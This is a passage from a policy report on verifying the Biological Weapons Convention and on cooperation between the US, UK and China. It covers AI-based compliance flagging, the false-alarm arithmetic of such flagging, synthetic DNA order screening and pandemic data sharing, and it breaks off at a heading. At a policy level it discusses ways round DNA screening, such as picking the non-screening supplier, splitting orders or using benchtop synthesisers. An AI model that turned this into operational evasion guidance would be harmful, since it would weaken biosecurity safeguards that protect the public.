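Since 1987, members have exchanged information each year through confidence-building measures, which take the place of inspections. They fill in forms about their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The exchange is a political commitment, and nobody checks the answers.

In 2025, 113 states submitted declarations, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*. Of these, 74 restricted theirs to other governments, and the other 39 made theirs public. More than 70 members of the convention submitted nothing.

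The United States and Britain file declarations every year, publish them and admit to past weapons programmes. China also files regularly but has generally kept its declarations from the public. The United States complains that the Chinese declarations are incomplete, and the Washington Times (2025) reports that the State Department again criticised Beijing for failing to disclose details. American officials believe that China had an offensive programme before it joined the convention in 1984, but China says it has never had one.

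The United States, the United Kingdom and China all submit declarations under the convention, but this is weaker evidence of openness than it may seem. The State Department notes that Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research. The secret American projects of 2001 showed that an open government can also omit information, perhaps because its lawyers read the forms narrowly.

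### What Washington and Beijing accuse each other of

American officials state outright that Russia has a weapons programme, but they make a weaker charge against China. In 2024 they wrote that China had continued activities with potential weapons uses, "including possible development of toxins for military purposes". The Washington Times (2024) says that this was the first time the US government had publicly raised Chinese research on marine toxins. A year later the State Department added that the Chinese military was using AI in its biological and toxin work.

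Outsiders can't judge these claims from the public evidence. Marine toxins can be used as poisons or medicines. One painkiller on the market, for example, is a synthetic copy of a substance in sea snail venom. A military hospital might study such toxins for good reasons, but a weapons laboratory might study them too.

The two governments used to discuss these concerns directly. Chinese officials did not appear for a video conference planned for the 2021 compliance report and cited technical problems, according to The Washington Times (2021). It was their first refusal in four years, and they refused again the following year (The Washington Times, 2022).

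China's main accusation concerns laboratories that the Pentagon supports abroad. In March 2022 a foreign ministry spokesman said the United States had 336 of them in 30 countries and demanded an explanation. The Pentagon's funding comes through a programme that began by securing dangerous materials left over from the Soviet Union. In Ukraine these laboratories mostly belong to the health and agriculture authorities, and UN disarmament officials said they knew of no weapons programme there. Chinese officials also want answers about Fort Detrick, the army base in Maryland where the United States once developed biological weapons. Each government has at times suggested that the other's laboratories started the COVID-19 pandemic.

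Chinese suspicion has some basis in history. Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of people in China with germ experiments and attacks during the Second World War, and American officials then protected its scientists from prosecution in return for their data. This history helps explain why some people in China are receptive to the claims about Ukraine, though it does not make those claims true.

AI could make these disputes worse even if neither country is building a weapon. The title of *Trump-Xi Summit*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), puts perception ahead of capability as a possible source of risk. An American official who reads that a Chinese military institute has bought computing power for protein design might expand American research on toxins, which would alarm Beijing in turn, another example of the security dilemma. The September 2026 incident channel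 doesn't help much because the two governments set it up for AI incidents, not for questions about each other's laboratories.

### The working group in Geneva

After the failure in 2001, members did not seriously return to verification for two decades. In 2021, US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan called on them to give up "old all-or-nothing mindsets" (Sullivan, 2021, *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*), which suggested that the Biden administration was more willing to talk. In 2022, members created a working group with a mandate to develop measures "including possible legally binding measures" (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*). Its seven topics include verification, declarations and help for poorer members.

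The group works by consensus, so any member can block the result. In August 2025 it received its first full draft, called a "rolling text". Members had hoped to finish that December, during the convention's fiftieth year, but the session closed without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). The annual meeting of members that followed could not adopt a programme of work, according to the official report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties. Russia was responsible for the deadlock. By CBW Events' count, about a dozen delegations spoke, and none openly backed Russia.

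Progress was faster in 2026. During a week in February, the share of the draft with at least informal agreement rose from about 60 to 75 percent. By the end of the August session it was 93.5 percent, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates how close members are to a deal, because the remaining passages are the difficult ones and no member is committed to any paragraph until all members accept the whole draft. They will have five days to finish it at the last session, which is due to open in Geneva on 7 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

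The American, British and Chinese positions differ, though less neatly than one might expect of rivals.

| Subject | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Wants talks limited to Articles I and II, and questions wording about legally binding measures | Supports stronger checks, and backed the protocol in 2001 | Wants a legally binding protocol |
| Scientific advice | Accepts an expert body, but opposes language on regional and gender balance | Supports an expert body | Accepts an expert body, and wants recognition for guidelines written in Tianjin |
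| Assistance to other members | Objects to funding from outside the membership | Helps pay for experts from developing countries to attend | Wants fewer limits on trade in biotechnology, and hosts regional training |

The United States wants verification to concentrate on Articles I and II, which has some logic because they contain the ban itself. Many other members want to verify all the articles, including Article X, which promises cooperation in peaceful biology. They could then accuse a rich country of breaking the treaty if it refused to sell them equipment. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes such transfer controls as one of the most contested issues in August. American restrictions on Chinese biotechnology companies give China an obvious interest in the issue, so the trade rivalry affects the talks in Geneva.

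DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary for arms control, told senators in March that agreements without verification and enforcement create an "illusion of security". That position resembles China's demand for a binding protocol, but Washington has not proposed a binding system that would meet its own standard. While Washington blocks a protocol, Beijing can ask for one with little risk of being bound by it, and it has not had to say which Chinese military laboratories it would open to inspection. Its support for binding verification is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept, as is its support for UN oversight of AI.

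A pettier dispute concerns the Tianjin guidelines on responsible conduct for scientists, which Chinese, American and other experts wrote together and published in 2021. In August the American delegation asked to delete a reference to them. China had wanted members to "endorse" the guidelines and said it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore helped write the guidelines, and they impose no duties on any government, so it is hard to see a security reason for deleting the reference.

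Competition between the United States and China is not the main obstacle in the working group. CBW Events names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that objected to the general direction of the draft in recent sessions. The United States has been alone on some points, for instance in opposing contributions from bodies such as the European Union, against the wishes of its allies.

If the December session succeeds, it will recommend a body of scientific advisers, a system for matching members that need help with those that offer it, and another working group on verification. The advisers could help members deal with AI. A committee of up to 25 experts would produce reports, temporary groups could study particular subjects, and members would hear from the advisers every year instead of every five years. The chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by mentioning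 reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature.

Inspections are much further off. A review conference in 2027 would have to create the new working group on verification, and the group would then have to reach agreement. The next review conference after that is due in 2032.

### Trump's AI verification system

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Donald Trump blamed reckless experiments for the pandemic and announced that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He spoke about biological weapons for less than two minutes, and the White House published no plan to go with the announcement.

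The idea surprised diplomats because the United States had resisted verification for over twenty years. Russia called it "brilliant". Fluegel, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in early December, thought members should act on the president's interest without worrying too much about the details. He suggested that an administration eager to export American AI might pay for tools to help poorer members with their declarations.

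The details did not follow. On 15 December the American delegation held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where DiNanno and officials from three other departments spoke. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. DiNanno said that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an attack and screen DNA orders. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that he mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it with AI there.

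The United States submitted no working paper on the plan to the December session. When the August 2026 session opened, its only working paper was from Iran, on attacks on medical and biological facilities. Fluegel was right that the speech created an opening, but the Trench's scepticism has held up better.

The idea is still worth considering because much relevant data exists. The Georgetown article lists members' declarations, scientific papers, patents, budgets, procurement notices, trade flows and satellite images. A program that reads many languages could compare what a country declares with what its scientists publish. It might detect that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing on a dangerous virus, or that a small institute had bought far more equipment than its stated work required. A human analyst would then review the case. Orders for synthetic DNA would be another source,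 if the companies that receive them were willing to share them.

This kind of data has exposed a programme before. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq spent years looking for biological weapons that the government denied having. In 1995 they worked out from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium (the nutrient in which bacteria multiply), far more than its hospitals could have used. Confronted with the numbers, Iraq admitted producing biological agents.

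Records of conversations with AI models are a newer source, which the Georgetown article does not discuss. The five cases Anthropic published in September 2026 closely resemble the leads such a system would produce. But the records belong to private companies, most of them American, and few Chinese officials would accept a verdict based on what an American company chose to hand over.

The choice of model would cause a similar argument. The strongest models are American and closed, so China could not examine the model used to assess it. Members could instead use an open-weight model, perhaps a Chinese one, which every government could run on the same data to check the result. But a government with something to hide could also run the model, and adjust its purchases and publications until they were no longer flagged.

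### A hundred false alarms

Lawful laboratories so outnumber unlawful ones that even an accurate detection system would flag mostly lawful sites, and better diplomacy can't solve this problem. Suppose the world has 10,000 lawful biological sites and 5 unlawful ones. An AI system flags 90 percent of the unlawful sites and only 1 percent of the lawful ones, which would be very good performance. It would flag 4 or 5 unlawful sites and about 100 lawful ones, so only about 4 percent of the flagged sites would be unlawful.

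The result depends mostly on how often the system wrongly flags lawful sites.

| Lawful sites wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Chance that a flagged site is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 4.5 | About 1 in 110 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.5 | About 1 in 23 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4.5 | About 1 in 3 |

The system is still useful in the middle case. It raises the chance that a site is unlawful from about 1 in 2,000 to nearly 90 times that if the site is flagged, and gives inspectors about 105 sites to check instead of 10,005. That number is manageable, since chemical industry inspectors made more than 200 visits in a normal year before the pandemic. But 96 percent of the flagged sites would be lawful, so a flag alone would not justify an accusation. There is also about a 40 percent chance that the system misses at least one of the five violators, so the absence of a flag would not prove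 a state's innocence.

A second check could shorten the list. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's, it would leave about four unlawful sites and one lawful one. In practice the mistakes would be related, because a vaccine company that looks suspicious for buying large fermenters and keeping its research secret will probably look suspicious in a second set of records too.

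The false alarms would also fall unevenly. The Georgetown article warns that a system trained on public data would watch open countries most closely and would have almost no information from the 65 percent of declarations that are restricted. In a hypothetical case, 4,000 of the lawful sites are in open countries, where plentiful data leads to a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, and the other 6,000 are in secretive countries, where the rate is a third of 1 percent. The open countries would then receive 80 of the 100 false alarms, and they might reasonably respond by publishing less.

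Nobody knows what the real rates would be. Developers usually measure such a system by testing it on known cases, but only a few biological weapons programmes are known, and most are decades old. A system that recognised a programme like the Soviet Union's in the 1970s might miss one that uses cloud laboratories and small, automated equipment.

In the race model, a check could miss many breaches and still deter cheating. But the model leaves out the harm done by false alarms, each of which lets a government that already distrusts another cite a computer as authority for its suspicions. If the system flagged a military hospital in Shanghai for buying toxins, an American politician might announce that AI had found a Chinese weapons laboratory, and Beijing would have no quick way to disprove it.

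### Why a flag needs an inspection

Only people on site can settle most of these cases. They can ask the staff what the equipment is for, compare the answers with purchase records, take samples, and notice a locked corridor that is missing from the floor plan. The convention does not provide for such visits. An AI system would make them more efficient but cannot replace them.

Governments resist visits for the reasons they gave in 2001, and rivalry in biotechnology has strengthened some of those reasons. A Chinese inspector at an American drug company, or an American one in Shenzhen, would be close to data that both governments now treat as strategic. Military laboratories are even more sensitive, because a list of the antidotes a country is developing shows where it has no defence. Governments also fear being singled out. If the United States and its allies had most of the money and the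 best AI models, other members would expect those countries' enemies to be the ones flagged.

The inspectors in Iraq had sweeping powers only because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council had imposed them. No one can impose such inspections on a permanent member of the Council. Inspectors could visit a laboratory in China, Britain or the United States only if its government agreed, either in advance through a treaty or case by case.

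The Georgetown article proposes a more modest, voluntary one-year trial that would use only declarations and public data. A flagged government would receive the reasoning and have time to reply in writing before anyone asked for formal consultations. The three governments could also test the system by inventing a few fake weapons programmes, hiding traces of them in a copy of the data, and counting how many the system found and how many real laboratories it flagged. That would at least replace the guesses in the table with measurements, without site inspections. It also would not require a new treaty on AI and biological weapons, an idea that *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) calls disconnected from reality.

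If a flag remained in doubt, a government could invite foreign experts to visit. France and Germany have both held voluntary exercises of this kind in the past decade or so, in which scientists from other members toured a laboratory and asked questions. Such a visit can clear up a false alarm about the laboratory itself, but the visitors learn little about the rest of the country because the host chooses which laboratory to show.

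## Screening orders for synthetic DNA across borders

In synthesis screening, companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA check what their customers order and who those customers are. Screening may stop an attacker before any laboratory work begins, and companies can do it without letting in foreign inspectors.

An AI model can describe or design a virus, but someone still has to make it. Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, calls obtaining synthetic DNA the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), written by staff of a fund that pays for work on screening, reports that a search of more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, found none that looked as promising. Unlike the purchase of a pipette, a DNA order gives some evidence of the buyer's plans, because it includes a name and a sequence. The main people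 screening would miss are those who already have a live pathogen and so do not need to build one.

### From order to refusal

DNA is written in four chemical letters, called nucleotides. A supplier's software compares stretches of the ordered sequence with a database of known genes. It flags the order if a stretch matches a sequence of concern, meaning a gene that helps make a pathogen or toxin dangerous. The American framework of 2024 initially used stretches of 200 letters, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and its 2026 replacement covers any order of 50 letters or more. Short pieces are harder to judge because they contain less information.

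The supplier also checks the customer. Staff confirm that the person exists and works where they claim to, then look at their publications and check sanctions lists. If the software flags an order, a biologist reviews it and may ask the customer what it is for. A known vaccine group that orders a gene from a dangerous virus can usually explain why. If the same order comes from a new company with a rented desk and no scientists, the supplier should refuse it and tell the authorities. Suppliers do not always do this. In a case described by IFP, the buyers had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked them anything.

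Free software can do the sequence comparison, so most of the cost of screening comes from checking customers. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210. For a new customer's first order, the human check would add 7 to 20 percent to the price, and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2 percent.

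AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in screening software, and developers have updated it in response. Horvitz (2026) found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that the updated tools performed well, but called for new approaches. IFP considers these gaps less urgent than the number of suppliers that do not screen at all.

### What the three governments require

American screening policy has mostly followed events. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins with the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and describes a series of reactive steps by government and industry. One prompt came from Britain in 2006, when a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat (EBRC, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, 2022).

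The Biden administration's 2024 framework told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, but it relied on suppliers' own statements that they did so. In May 2025 Trump ordered a revision or replacement. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. When the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone spending federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must send each order through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible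 for up to five years.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from any supplier. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for its new work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*.

A bill in Congress would cover the whole American market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in January 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The commerce secretary would have a year to write binding rules for anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or the machines that produce it, according to a summary by ARI (2026), a campaign group. A similar bill is before the House. If the current Congress does not pass them, both bills will lapse in early January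 2027 and their sponsors will have to start again.

Industry is unusually keen on this law. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in support of mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). DNA companies that screen orders pay for checks that their competitors can skip, and a law would make them all pay. For the AI companies, the law would put part of the burden of stopping misuse on another industry.

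Britain has guidance on screening but no penalties for ignoring it. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what the government expects of everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA. In July 2026 the government said it would decide within a year whether to make the guidance law (UK government, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, 2026). A month later, ministers in Burnham's new government were considering amending existing laws to require customer checks and reports of suspicious orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

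The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe estimated that mandatory screening would bring Britain £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, with a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply costs of about £60 million a year. The benefits depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one, and nobody can measure either well.

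China's Biosecurity Law requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register their purchases so that officials can trace them. The law does not set out a procedure for checking DNA sequences, and it is unclear whether regulators have added one. IFP's June account of planned legislation covers the United States, the EU, Britain and New Zealand, but for China it mentions only "significant steps" by leading companies. Chinese companies, like American and British ones, need a licence to export some genetic material from listed pathogens, so they have a legal reason to check what foreign customers order.

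| State | Position in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | New policy, in full force from October 2027 | Buyers using federal life sciences money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Suppliers and their customers, with public money for NIST if Congress provides it |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since 2024, with a law under consideration | Nobody | Suppliers that choose to screen, and their customers |
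| China | Biosecurity Law, export licences and company practice | Buyers of listed items and exporters; any wider duty to screen is unclear | Suppliers that screen, and their customers |

### The tenth supplier

Suppose ten companies sell gene-length DNA and nine of them screen orders perfectly. A terrorist who knows which one does not will order from it, and screening by the other nine will not stop him. If he does not know, he can keep trying companies until he finds it, as long as a refusal has no consequences.

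The buyer is less likely to succeed when suppliers report the orders they refuse. Suppose each report gives the police an even chance of stopping him before his next attempt. He has a 10 percent chance of choosing the careless supplier first, a 5 percent chance of being refused once, escaping the police and choosing it second, and so on. His total chance of success is about 20 percent.

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer knows who does not | Buyer guesses, and refusals have no consequences | Buyer guesses, and each refusal carries a 50% risk of being stopped |
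|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 8 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 9 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 10 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

IFP also argues that screening can reduce risk even if some suppliers don't take part. In its model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, the benefit rises quickly once more than 50 to 60 percent of suppliers screen, and risk falls meaningfully at around 70 to 80 percent. The essay compares this with hidden tracking devices in American cars, which reduced theft in some cities although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. The comparison slightly overstates the case for partial screening, because a car thief has to steal repeatedly to make a living, while a terrorist may need to succeed only once.

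The benefit also depends on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen, and IFP warns against publishing lists of those that do. The new American policy will create such a list. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will publish the approved suppliers so that scientists know where they may buy. A company missing from the list may still screen, so an attacker could not be sure which suppliers don't, but would have fewer to try. A law covering every supplier would remove most of the problem within the United States.

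Effective screening depends heavily on China, which has 33 percent of the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA that IFP counts worldwide. The United States has 25 percent and the EU 11 percent. If every supplier outside China screened and none inside it did, coverage would be 67 percent, just short of the range IFP wants. If only American suppliers screened, it would be 25 percent. These shares count companies rather than sales, which is the better measure because an attacker needs only one small supplier.

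### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so there may be no outside order to screen. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), from a commission set up by Congress, warned that such machines could bypass screening. Few laboratories own one today, but the machines can make increasingly long sequences.

The new American policy requires benchtop DNA synthesisers bought with federal life sciences money to block any job that a tested screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. It does not cover machines already in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the government encourages manufacturers to take back or exchange old machines but does not require it, 王 reports.

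The United States, Britain and China would spend less by agreeing now on built-in checks for DNA synthesis machines than by modifying thousands of machines later. A country that imports a machine without these checks would have trouble adding them by law. Manufacturers are easier to reach than buyers, and a common requirement would stop any of them from advertising an unchecked machine as more convenient. IFP found nobody in the world working full-time on the problem.

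### Chinese companies and the international bodies

Five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. One was GenScript, which does much of its manufacturing in China. The gene synthesis company of China's BGI joined later, according to IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives* (2017). The consortium has claimed that its members account for about 80 percent of world capacity. It could still include only a small share of companies, because its members are large and most suppliers outside it are small.

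The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent body in Geneva, has mapped more than 700 suppliers of synthetic DNA in 81 countries, according to a copy of its page kept by the Longterm Wiki. That total probably includes companies that make only short strands. IBBIS also offers free screening software that any supplier can run, including those in China.

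The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in which all three countries take part, has a standard for makers of gene-length DNA that covers checks on sequences and customers. Peresson (2025) of IBBIS notes in *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* that the standard gives few details, and the organisation is writing further guidance. ISO cannot require anyone to follow a standard, but a government can refer to one in its own law. China could therefore adopt the same checks as the United States without appearing to accept American rules.

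American money may also spread screening to other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty. According to IFP, a German supplier bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal grants. One supplier is weak evidence that screening will spread this way, but foreign suppliers do have an incentive to adopt it.

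For Chinese companies, other American policies weaken that incentive. A Chinese DNA supplier on the BIOSECURE list would eventually lose federally funded sales however well it screened, so it would have less reason to pay for NIST-tested screening. Its remaining customers would be those American rules do not cover. The US government could reduce this conflict by inviting listed companies to have their screening tested anyway, although the companies would gain little from it.

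### What rivals could share

Common standards are the easiest thing to share, while warnings about refused customers are the hardest and perhaps the most useful.

| What to share | Commercial secrecy | Privacy | Information hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for checks and records | Little concern | Little concern | Low if they leave out ways round the checks |
| Test sets of safe and suspicious orders | A supplier may not want rivals to see its failures | Little concern, if the customers are invented | High if public, because they show what the software misses |
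| Lists of sequences of concern | Little concern, except for a company's own database | None | Pathogen names are mostly public, but notes on why a sequence is dangerous are not |
| Warnings about refused customers | An order can reveal a drug company's plans | Serious, since the customer may be innocent | Low if the warning omits the sequence |

An independent tester could keep the dangerous part of a test set to itself and tell each supplier only its score. For routine checks, the three countries could agree on harmless sequences that every supplier's software must treat as dangerous. These would show whether a supplier was screening at all, but not how well it recognised a real threat.

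Lists of sequences raise a harder problem, because an enemy might learn from a government's additions what that government fears most. Cryptography can partly solve this. Scientists from American, European and Chinese institutions, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tsinghua University and China National GeneBank, have worked on SecureDNA, a system that scrambles both the order and the list before comparing them. The supplier does not see the list, and the system's operators do not see the order. Governments would still have to agree on who may add entries, since an unnecessary entry could block a competitor's legitimate product.

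The case for sharing refusals is strongest when screening is good but imperfect. Suppose each of ten suppliers catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. If they share nothing and their mistakes are unrelated, a buyer who tries all ten has a 65 percent chance of getting a dangerous order past at least one. If every supplier learns of the first refusal and turns the buyer away, the chance falls to 10 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because suppliers would miss some of the same orders and some buyers would use a second identity. Sharing also would not stop a supplier that ignores the warnings. But it could reveal that someone was dividing a suspicious order among several companies, which no single supplier can see. IFP reports early work on an industry clearing house for sharing refusals.

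Sharing warnings about refused customers across borders faces considerable obstacles. British law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries without comparable protection, and Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police without official approval. If one supplier refused a scientist because of a clerical mistake, every other supplier could refuse her too, and she would have nobody to appeal to. Officials would also worry that the other government might use the warnings to watch foreign researchers.

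A limited system might avoid some of these problems. Suppliers could send a neutral body the identifying details of each customer they refuse, in scrambled form, with the date but nothing about the sequence. If another supplier submitted the same person's details, the body would report a match, and the two companies' governments could decide whether to share more. The scrambling would need secret keys that no single government held, because otherwise a computer could scramble every possible passport number and compare the results. Entries should expire, and customers should be able to challenge them. IBBIS could be a candidate to run such a system, but the three governments have not announced one.

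Until then, a supplier in London that refuses a suspicious customer can tell the British police, who can contact Chinese police through Interpol. That may work for a serious case, but it is slow compared with placing an online order, which takes minutes. The US and Chinese governments have not said whether their incident channel would cover a refused DNA order if the buyer had used an AI model to design the sequence.

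### Why this may be easier than limits on AI models

In the race model, G is tiny for DNA screening. If AI-assisted checks work as well as the study found, requiring screening costs a state about a dollar per new customer. The state also loses some sales to people it would rather not supply. Screening protects its own population even if its rival does nothing, so neither state has to wait for the other.

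Screening has little effect on state weapons programmes, because a government can make its own DNA. This is a weakness, but it also makes agreement easier, because neither the United States nor China would have to open a military laboratory or reveal a model's weights. Experts in unofficial talks have also supported screening.

Screening has limits. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and she also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that even the 50-letter threshold leaves a gap for buyers who combine short pieces from several suppliers.

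No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so an absence of attacks would not show that screening works. Better evidence would come from test purchases, in which an independent team places suspicious-looking orders without warning the supplier. A 2025 study of this kind suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, but according to IFP, unpublished studies support the general finding.

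IFP wants 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous orders in realistic tests by 2030. Testing a small sample of suppliers would not be enough to confirm that they had met this target, because if 27 of 30 randomly chosen suppliers passed, the true share could be anywhere from about 74 to 97 percent. Testers would also need to measure how many honest scientists suppliers turned away and how long the checks delayed the others, since a supplier can catch every dangerous order by refusing all orders.

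American, British and Chinese testers could run the test purchases together, using the agreed harmless sequences and ordering from suppliers in all three countries. The governments would have to approve the plan in advance, or a Chinese team placing suspicious orders in California might be mistaken for real attackers. The testers could publish the combined pass rate and give each supplier's result only to its own government, so that attackers wouldn't learn which suppliers had failed.

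## Sharing data on outbreaks and pathogens

DNA screening cannot stop a virus that comes from an animal or escapes from a laboratory. Once such a virus is spreading, the best chance of limiting the harm is to detect it early and warn other countries. Governments agreed to do this long before frontier AI, but COVID-19 showed how poorly rivals can keep that agreement.

### How an unusual outbreak comes to light

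Local health authorities learn of most outbreaks from doctors who see several patients with the same unexplained illness. Laboratories then test samples for known causes. If they find none, they can sequence all the genetic material in a sample and compare it with databases of known organisms. This method, metagenomic sequencing, can identify a virus nobody has seen before if it resembles a known one, but it costs much more than a routine test.

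Sewage can give an earlier warning because infected people shed genetic material from many viruses, often before they see a doctor. Testing it for one known virus is cheap, but finding an unknown one is harder. Suppose one in every 100 million genetic fragments in a city's sewage comes from a new virus once 1 percent of residents have caught it. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments would find about ten from the virus. If only 0.1 percent of residents had caught it, the laboratory would find about one and probably overlook it.

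Faint signals are also hard to confirm. Italian scientists reported traces of the COVID-19 virus in sewage collected in Milan and Turin in December 2019, but a Dutch laboratory could not verify them, according to *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). SAGO, a group of independent experts, wrote the assessment for the World Health Organization (WHO).

Under the International Health Regulations, which cover nearly every country, officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent health event. The government must then notify the WHO within 24 hours if the event meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it might lead to limits on travel or trade. This duty applies whatever the cause, including a suspected leak or attack. But the WHO cannot fine a government that fails to notify it, or send inspectors without that government's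 consent.

Governments that report outbreaks honestly can also face travel bans as a result. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 25 November 2021, and Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries the same day.

AI already searches news and official notices for signs of disease. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, picked up reports of pneumonia in Wuhan but rated their seriousness at only three out of five. An epidemiologist in New York had started preparing her own alert about four hours earlier, after receiving an email. Today's language models can process more sources and probably evaluate them better, but little public evidence shows how much sooner they find real outbreaks. Google Flu Trends, an older forecasting tool that estimated influenza from web searches, overestimated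 it in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

### What happened to the COVID-19 data

The WHO's office in China learned of the Wuhan cases on 31 December 2019, and the first full genome became public on 11 January 2020, which allowed laboratories elsewhere to start making tests. That was fast by historical standards, but some Chinese scientists had sequences sooner. On 28 December a researcher in Beijing sent a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a public database run by the US government. GenBank's staff asked for missing technical details, got no answer and never published the sequence. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. If cases double every five days, a two-week delay multiplies them by about seven.

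The United States had also reduced what it could learn directly. In the two years before the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14. An American who trained Chinese outbreak investigators left in July 2019 and was not replaced.

International teams went to China three times, and the visit in early 2021 was specifically about the virus's origin. SAGO took over the question later that year. The table shows the status of the main requests as of June 2025.

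| What investigators wanted | What they received |
|---|---|
| Tests of blood stored in Wuhan before the outbreak | Chinese scientists tested 43,850 samples and found no antibodies to the virus |
| Genetic data from Wuhan's Huanan market, collected in January 2020 | Released in 2023 |
| 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | Nothing |
| More detail on animals sold at Wuhan's markets | Nothing |
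| Staff health records and safety files from Wuhan laboratories | Spoken assurances from one laboratory, but no files |
| The evidence behind American intelligence reports | Nothing beyond the published reports |
| The evidence behind a German government report | A reply that Germany was still preparing the report |

Chinese scientists had held the market data for three years, and SAGO learned of the data only after foreign researchers had analysed them. The data showed that animals able to catch the virus had been at the market, but by 2023 it was too late to test those animals or the farms that supplied them.

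Of the 174 earliest known patients, about 33 percent of those with usable records had a link to the Huanan market and 45 percent had no link to any market. The virus may have first passed to people at the market, or an infected person may have brought it there and spread it in the crowd. The first figures are also harder to interpret because doctors could initially use contact with the market as one reason to count someone as a case.

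SAGO concluded that most published evidence favours a natural origin, in which the virus passed from bats to people directly or through another animal. But nobody has identified an intermediate animal, and the closest known bat viruses, which share about 96 to 97 percent of the genome, are too distant to be the direct source. SAGO found no scientific support for deliberate manipulation, or for the idea that frozen food brought the virus to Wuhan. It could not confirm or rule out a laboratory accident because it had not received the records it needed.

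### What Washington and Beijing say about the origin

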